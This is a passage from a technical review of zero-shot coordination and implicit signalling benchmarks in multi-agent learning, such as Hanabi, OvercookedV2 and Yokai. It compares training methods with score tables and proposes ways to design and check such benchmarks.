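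A model can answer correctly about someone's beliefs and still make poor decisions. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models household and scheduling tasks in which different people had different information. In some conditions, they supplied the correct beliefs to test whether a model used them. Across six model configurations, those that were better at inferring beliefs were not consistently better at acting on them.

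*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a test that depends on action. One agent knows where a treasure is and has ten rounds to influence a partner who doesn't, with speech allowed only in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The agent should help the partner in some games and mislead them in others, so always heading straight for the treasure would not work in both kinds of game.

### Building a model of the partner into the agent

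Designers can also prompt or train an agent to consider its partner. In Agashe and colleagues' Hanabi tests, asking GPT-4-turbo to interpret its partner's moves before choosing its own raised its average score from 10.3 to 13.3 points. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) goes further by using inverse planning, with a language model predicting what a person would do under each possible goal. If such a robot infers goals well, that is partly because its designers built this reasoning into the system.

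*ToM2Vec* (2026) instead trains a language model to predict the internal numerical states of its partner's network. The agent and its partner must be the same model during training, so success with a copy would not show that the agent can understand a different model.

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) argues that high scores between familiar partners can hide a failure to model others. The thesis describes BEACON, a method for training Hanabi agents that are not language models. BEACON sorts recorded games by style of play and trains a specialist in each style. A main agent then learns to cooperate with all the specialists. As the main agent continues to train, BEACON guesses the hidden cards from the game so far and simulates how different specialists would continue.

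The best version of BEACON averaged 24.2 points both with itself and with separately trained BEACON agents. With agents trained by other methods, it averaged 13.5, compared with 4.4 for level 4 off-belief learning in the same test. Without the simulated continuations, this average fell to 11.2, although both figures are uncertain by about 2 points. In games with 30 people who were new to Hanabi, BEACON averaged 17.5 points, about the same as off-belief learning (17.0) and far above a self-play agent (2.1).

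BEACON trains with different kinds of partner, which apparently makes it easier to play with. But the trained agent might still not form any belief about the particular person it is playing with. It could have learned a cautious style that suits most people, much as an Alice that always removes the wall can succeed with almost any Bob.

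## What a benchmark needs in order to test implicit signalling

A cautious style can work well with most partners, so a high score is evidence of implicit signalling only if the game offers no easier way to earn it. In the original Overcooked, the cooks have nothing to signal because every order is for onion soup and both cooks see everything. Each cook can work out a good plan for the pair from what they see, and they fail only if they choose clashing plans at the same time.

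Agents from different training runs still did badly together in some kitchens, and Gessler and colleagues suspected that this was because they encountered states they had never seen in training. For example, when a person left plates on several counters, a trained agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up an onion and putting it down again, even though it could still carry out every step of the recipe.

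To test this, they trained ten agents by standard self-play and ten more by self-play from varied starting points. At intervals, they had the agents in the second group play with each other, saved every tenth state, and started the next round of training from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself. The table gives average scores in the five standard kitchens, where each correct delivery earns 20 points.

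| Kitchen | Usual starts, own partner | Usual starts, other run | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners even before the starts were varied. In Counter Circuit, varied starts raised the cross-play score from about three soups to seven. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents failed mostly because they had seen too few situations, and that the game is unsuitable for testing coordination between strangers. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8, but in Coordination Ring 71 of the original 118 points remained. The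 saved states also came from games among the same ten agents, so each agent had practised in the situations its later partners tended to create, which is impossible with a real stranger.

A game can be hard for agents that haven't trained together even when all of them see everything. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different destination, which they can do in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 990 points with the partners they had trained with but 77 with others. Kang and colleagues raised the average with new partners to 957 by training agents with partners that lost points for entering certain states and so learned different routes. But no agent in this game knows anything that the others don't, so it tests whether agents can divide up the work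 with new partners, not whether one can reveal a goal to another.

### Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar codes

Gessler and colleagues designed the *Button Game* to show how a lack of practice can look like a clash of conventions. As in Cat & Dog, Bob has to guess which animal Alice sees. Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which controls two light bulbs. If she presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights up for a cat and bulb $2a + 1$ for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means cat and an odd-numbered one dog, whichever button she presses.

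Agents trained by self-play failed with unfamiliar partners, even though Alice and Bob have nothing to agree on. Suppose one Alice always presses button 1. Her Bob sees only bulbs 2 and 3, and learns what to do for each. If he then meets an Alice who always presses button 4, he sees bulb 8 or 9 for the first time and has not learned how to respond.

The scores here look just like those in Cat & Dog, but the remedy is different. Gessler and colleagues trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and he guessed correctly with every Alice he met. In Cat & Dog, practice with a random Alice would only teach Bob that the light means nothing. Researchers can use this difference to roughly diagnose a gap between self-play and cross-play. If more varied practice closes the gap, the agents probably understood each other's signals well enough but were confused by unfamiliar surroundings.

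### What OvercookedV2 hides

In *OvercookedV2*, a block called the recipe indicator displays the current order, which only a cook standing nearby can read. In Gessler and colleagues' experiments, each cook saw two squares in every direction. The game chose one of two recipes at random and chose again after a successful delivery. It also placed the cooks at random. Without this randomness, a pair could memorize one sequence of moves, no matter how much of the kitchen the designers hid.

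Gessler and colleagues built three families of layouts, each with a simple kitchen and a larger one. They differ in how the uninformed cook can find out the order:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can accept a penalty and press the button that reveals the order, or the cooks can use a code.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both cooks learn when a delivery was correct. Strangers could use this feedback to build a code while they play.
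- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The uninformed cook has to infer the order from the ingredients that the other cook carries and puts in the pot.

The researchers trained ten agents with each of four methods. One of these, *fictitious co-play*, trains an agent with eight self-play agents, saved at three stages of their training. The table gives average scores. Delivering a wrong dish lost the pair 20 points, so a negative score means the pair would have done better to deliver nothing.

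| Layout | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, other run | Varied starts, other run | Other-play, other run | Fictitious co-play, other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
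| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

No method came close to the scores that self-play agents earned with their own partners. Varied starts helped much less than in the original game, and in Grounded Coordination Ring they didn't help at all, as one would expect if the agents were using incompatible codes.

### What the score of 112 says about Demo Cook Simple

Demo Cook Simple is the purest test of implicit signalling in the set, because ingredients are the only natural clue to the order. Varied starts also helped most there. They raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, while other-play reached only 47. Self-play agents scored 172 with their own partners, so varied starts closed more than half of the gap.

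The obvious explanation is that this layout resembles the Button Game. An ingredient in the pot means the same thing in every training run, as an even-numbered bulb does. Agents may have failed, with a score of 36, mostly because they had only practised responding to the ingredient in familiar situations.

Varied starts could also have changed the signals themselves. Each practice game began from a point partway through another game, with the agents' memories blank. The agents could still see any ingredient already in the pot, but they would often have missed the start of a code that relied on earlier moves, so they may have learned to rely more on ingredients and less on codes. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but under either one, strangers in this kitchen can understand each other much better than the 36 suggests. Varied starts added only 20 points in Demo Cook Wide.

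The recipes also limit what Demo Cook can test. In these layouts, each recipe consists of three units of a single ingredient, so the informed cook reveals the order with the first ingredient it fetches. It never has to choose between a quick step that reveals nothing and a slower one that reveals the goal, as it would if both soups needed an onion. Demo Cook therefore tests whether the uninformed cook can infer the goal from an action, but hardly tests whether the informed cook will choose an action because it reveals the goal.

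### Attention sharing and the view of the kitchen

Benintendi and colleagues returned to Demo Cook Simple in October 2026 with a method called MATE, short for "Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming". MATE gives agents a counterpart to human gaze, which people often follow to coordinate. An agent's neural network gives more weight to some parts of its view than to others. MATE turns these weights into a map and adds the map to what the partner sees at the next step.

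During training, each agent also learns to attend to the objects that its partner will attend to next. A program that recognises pots, ingredients and other useful objects supplies the list of these objects, since otherwise two agents could learn to attend to the same arbitrary patch of floor. MATE builds on other-play, so the training program relabels the ingredients for each agent and translates the maps to match.

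Benintendi and colleagues first tested MATE on the game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. The agents had seven rounds to point at cards before choosing in private. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with strangers. When the researchers removed other-play, the shared maps or the training on objects, matches between strangers fell to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

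In the kitchen, an agent sees only the part of its partner's map that overlaps its own view, so that the map doesn't reveal the order. MATE agents averaged 143 points with the partners they trained with and 132 in cross-play, where they were paired with strangers. Under the same conditions, the cross-play averages were 125 for high-entropy training, 117 for other-play and 104 for ordinary self-play. MATE's 7-point lead over high-entropy training is well within the uncertainty, since the 125 average has a standard error of 14 points.

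More surprisingly, the older methods did well. In Gessler and colleagues' version of this test, self-play had scored 36 and other-play 47. Benintendi and colleagues attribute other-play's improvement to a change in how the agents saw the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues had placed each agent's small view inside a blank map of the whole kitchen, which told the agent exactly where it was. Agents could then develop habits tied to particular squares, which relabelling the ingredients did not prevent. Benintendi and colleagues instead gave each agent a picture centred on one agent and cropped to what that agent could see.

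They caution that the old and new scores are not directly comparable, and they also used a different network. But if the cropped view explains most of the difference, it raised other-play's score by about 70 points, while MATE then added 15. A benchmark score can evidently depend more on a detail like this than on the training method being tested.

MATE also gives agents an extra channel, the shared map, so a score of 132 doesn't show that they can read a goal from actions alone. A human partner has no such map to share, although a camera could track the person's gaze. Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners.

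### When the gap shrinks for the wrong reason

Designers can easily leave a symmetry off the list that other-play needs. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, have agents learn the list. Let $\Pi^*$ be the set of policies with the best self-play score, among policies that still try every action occasionally. An *expected return symmetry* is a relabelling $\phi$ of observations and actions that turns each of these policies into another one in the set:

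$$\phi(\pi) \in \Pi^* \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi^*$$

Every symmetry of the game itself has this property, and so do some other relabellings. Suppose two players earn a point now if they both choose the first option, or a point on the next turn if they both choose the second. Swapping the options changes the game, because the players earn the point at a different time. The total is the same, so strangers could settle on either option, and other-play should prepare them for both.

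In the kitchen experiment, Muglich and colleagues began building each agent by training 12 self-play policies. They then searched for ways to translate one policy's observations and actions so that the policy scores well with another, and kept 16 translations. Finally, they trained the agent with other-play, using these translations in place of a list of symmetries. They tested the method in Grounded Coordination Simple, with five agents of each kind.

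The average cross-play score rose from 6.7 with ordinary self-play to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between them shrank from about 156 points to 12. Muglich and colleagues present this as more consistent coordination, but about 94% of the change came from agents doing worse with their own partners. Agents that never delivered anything would have no gap. The method was much more successful in Hanabi, where it raised the average cross-play score to 21.6, compared with 8.6 for other-play with all 120 colour relabellings, and hardly changed self-play scores.

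The kitchen result also shows how much these averages vary. In the same layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play had an average cross-play score of −55 in Gessler and colleagues' experiment and 6.7 in this one. The settings may have differed, but Muglich and colleagues also found that pairs tended to be either highly compatible or incompatible. An average over a few agents therefore depends heavily on which ones share a code.

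### A different ranking in Yokai

Several methods now do nearly as well with strangers as with their own partners in two-player Hanabi, so the game can no longer show which method is best. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) offers a harder card game. In its simplest version, nine cards in three colours lie face down, and the players must group them by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves a card, and then turns over a hint card or places one on the board. A hint can show several colours, and it doesn't have to be true.

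Each player knows the colours of some cards but not others, and moving a card is an implicit signal. If a player looks at two cards and puts them side by side, the partner can infer that they match. Either player can end the game early, which earns the pair far more points if the cards are in the right groups, but earns nothing or loses points if they are not. Ending early therefore benefits only players who have inferred the colours of cards they never saw.

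The table gives average scores for two players. It also shows how often a decision to end early was correct.

| Training method | Score, own partner | Score, other run | Early endings correct, own partner | Early endings correct, other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 78% |

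In Hanabi, agents trained with high entropy do best with partners they did not train with, followed by those trained with off-belief learning and then other-play. On this benchmark, other-play does best and off-belief learning does worst. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest that off-belief learning does poorly because hints can be false, which makes it harder to form beliefs from them. With three players, high-entropy agents learned to end the game immediately.

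Five people averaged 5.7 points over 25 games, higher than every cross-play score in the table. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers let them keep seeing the colour of every card they had looked at, while people had to remember. Without this help, other-play agents with the usual network scored zero.

Habits tied to location mattered in Yokai too. Agents trained with relabelled colours but a fixed board averaged 2.1 with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with rotated boards averaged 4.8, whether or not the colours were also relabelled. A designer who listed only the colour symmetry, as is usual in Hanabi, would have missed rotation, the symmetry that mattered most.

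Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple programs to read card colours from the agents' internal states. These programs were less accurate when an agent played with a stranger, which suggests that its beliefs about the board got worse along with its score. This measurement can help distinguish an agent that misreads its partner from one that understands its partner but plays badly.

### Making the goal matter without leaking it

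The possible goals should come up about equally often. If each delivery brought a new order and nine out of ten were for tomato soup, a cook who always made tomato soup would earn an average of 16 points per dish out of a possible 20. The right action also has to depend on the goal. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) tests whether a language model can infer another driver's intention from their car's movements. The correct response to one intention is the opposite of the correct response to the other, so no fixed response can win.

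The uninformed partner must be able to learn the goal only from the informed partner's behaviour. In a cooking task, it might instead pass close enough to the recipe indicator to read it, or work out the order from its rewards. A designer can check for such leaks by replacing the informed cook with one that behaves the same way whatever the order is. If the uninformed cook still does better than a cook who guesses, it is learning the order some other way.

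The goal must also be recoverable from the actions that the uninformed partner can see. To check this, a designer could train a separate observer to guess the order from the uninformed cook's view. The designer should train the observer on some informed cooks and test it on others, because otherwise it could succeed by learning a code that only the training cooks use. If the observer does no better than chance, a low score on the benchmark is not evidence about the partner's ability to read signals.

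A benchmark that hides too much can end up testing how well an agent keeps track of its partner, which is a different skill from inferring the partner's goal. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates where an out-of-sight partner is and what that partner will do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, the agent averaged 249 points in one layout, compared with 166 for the next best method. A designer could separate the two skills by adding a version in which the uninformed cook sees everything except the order.

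Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured whether hidden information makes a difference in 37 existing test scenarios. They trained agents in each scenario and tested whether knowing what one agent had seen and done improved predictions of a second agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own observations and actions could predict. The estimated improvement is rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated actions, so they shuffled the order of each agent's actions and counted a result only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled games.

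One agent's information helped predict the other's actions in only 1 of the 5 original Overcooked kitchens, but in 9 of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts. This is good evidence that the redesign worked. But memory brought no significant improvement in any of the 11, so these layouts may not test whether an agent can remember a signal and use it later. The results come from agents trained with two common methods, and a better method might make more use of memory. The measure also can't distinguish natural signals from arbitrary codes, since an onion on the counter would help predict a trained partner's actions just as well as a tomato in the hand.

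### What to compare a score with

Even in a well-designed kitchen, a score of 132 is hard to interpret without a reference score. The natural upper bound is the score of a pair in which both cooks know the order. Self-play with a hidden order is a poor substitute because its score depends on how well the pair learned. In Benintendi and colleagues' tests in Demo Cook Simple, one high-entropy setting scored 209 with its own partners, compared with 168 for ordinary self-play, so the upper bound there must be at least 209.

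The lower bound is what a pair can earn without any signals. In kitchens where one cook can reach everything, that cook could ignore its partner and alternate between the two soups. Gessler and colleagues introduced the 20-point penalty for wrong dishes to make this strategy worthless, and state that it would then earn zero on average. That would be true if a new order were drawn after every delivery. But they describe the game as drawing a new recipe after each successful delivery, which would leave the order unchanged after a wrong dish and make the next soup the right one. Half of all orders would then take one dish and earn 20 points. The other half would take two dishes and earn zero, because the penalty cancels the reward. The cook would average 10 points and 1.5 dishes per order, or about 6.7 points per dish, a third of what an informed cook earns.

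It is therefore safer to measure the lower bound than to assume it. The informed cook working alone provides another baseline, because a pair that does no better has gained nothing from signalling. If $L$ is the higher of these two baselines, $U$ is the score when both cooks know the order and $S$ is the score with unfamiliar partners, then

$$\frac{S - L}{U - L}$$

gives the share of the possible benefit that the pair achieved. Suppose that informed cooks could deliver ten dishes for 200 points. A score of 132 would then be 66% of the possible benefit if $L$ were zero, but only 49% if a cook who ignored all signals could earn 67.

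The choice of unfamiliar partners matters as much as the baselines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, point out that agents from other runs of the same method tend to resemble the partners an agent trained with. They created more varied partners by giving each one extra reward for certain events in the game, and then selected a group that called for different responses. They also allowed for the fact that some partners are harder to work with. For each partner $p$, they divided an agent's score by the score of an agent trained specifically for that partner, $\mathrm{BR}(p)$:

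$$\frac{J(\pi, p)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(p), p)}$$

Wang and colleagues then compared how different kinds of partner ranked five training methods with how human partners ranked them. In the table, 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Partners used in the test | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Varied partners from *ZSC-Eval* | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Programs that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
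| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, a single method changing rank can move these figures a lot. Still, in Counter Circuit, the ranking with self-play partners was almost unrelated to the ranking with people. Varied partners are a better substitute for people, but both kitchens come from the original game, so Wang and colleagues' results don't show that the substitute also works when one partner has to infer a hidden goal. Testing that would require people to play in a kitchen like Demo Cook.

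### Hiding or swapping the signal

A high score with strangers still doesn't show which information the uninformed partner used. To find out, a researcher can change what that partner sees while leaving the rest of the game alone. In the kitchen, for example, the program could hide whatever the informed cook is carrying, or show a mushroom when the cook is really carrying a tomato. If the pot would give the order away, the program has to change its appearance too. The results should depend on how the uninformed cook works out the order:

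| Change to what the uninformed cook sees | If it relies on ingredients | If it relies on a counter code | If it ignores signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried ingredient hidden | Has to guess | No change | No change |
| Carried ingredient swapped | Makes the wrong soup | No change | No change |
| Item on the counter swapped | No change | Makes the wrong soup | No change |

Swapping the ingredient a partner carries is more informative than hiding it. Hiding it puts the cook in an unfamiliar situation, so the cook's score may fall for the same reason as in the Button Game. But if the cook confidently makes mushroom soup after seeing a swapped-in mushroom, it must have been using the ingredient to infer the order. Tests of language models should also vary the wording, since changing only the wording altered the models' choices in Cat & Dog.

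Testing the informed partner requires a different change. Suppose the informed cook fetches a tomato before the nearer onion. A researcher can test whether it does this to inform its colleague by showing the colleague the order and making sure the informed cook knows the colleague has seen it. A cook that made the detour only to signal should now start with the onion. If it still fetches the tomato first, the detour was just its usual route.
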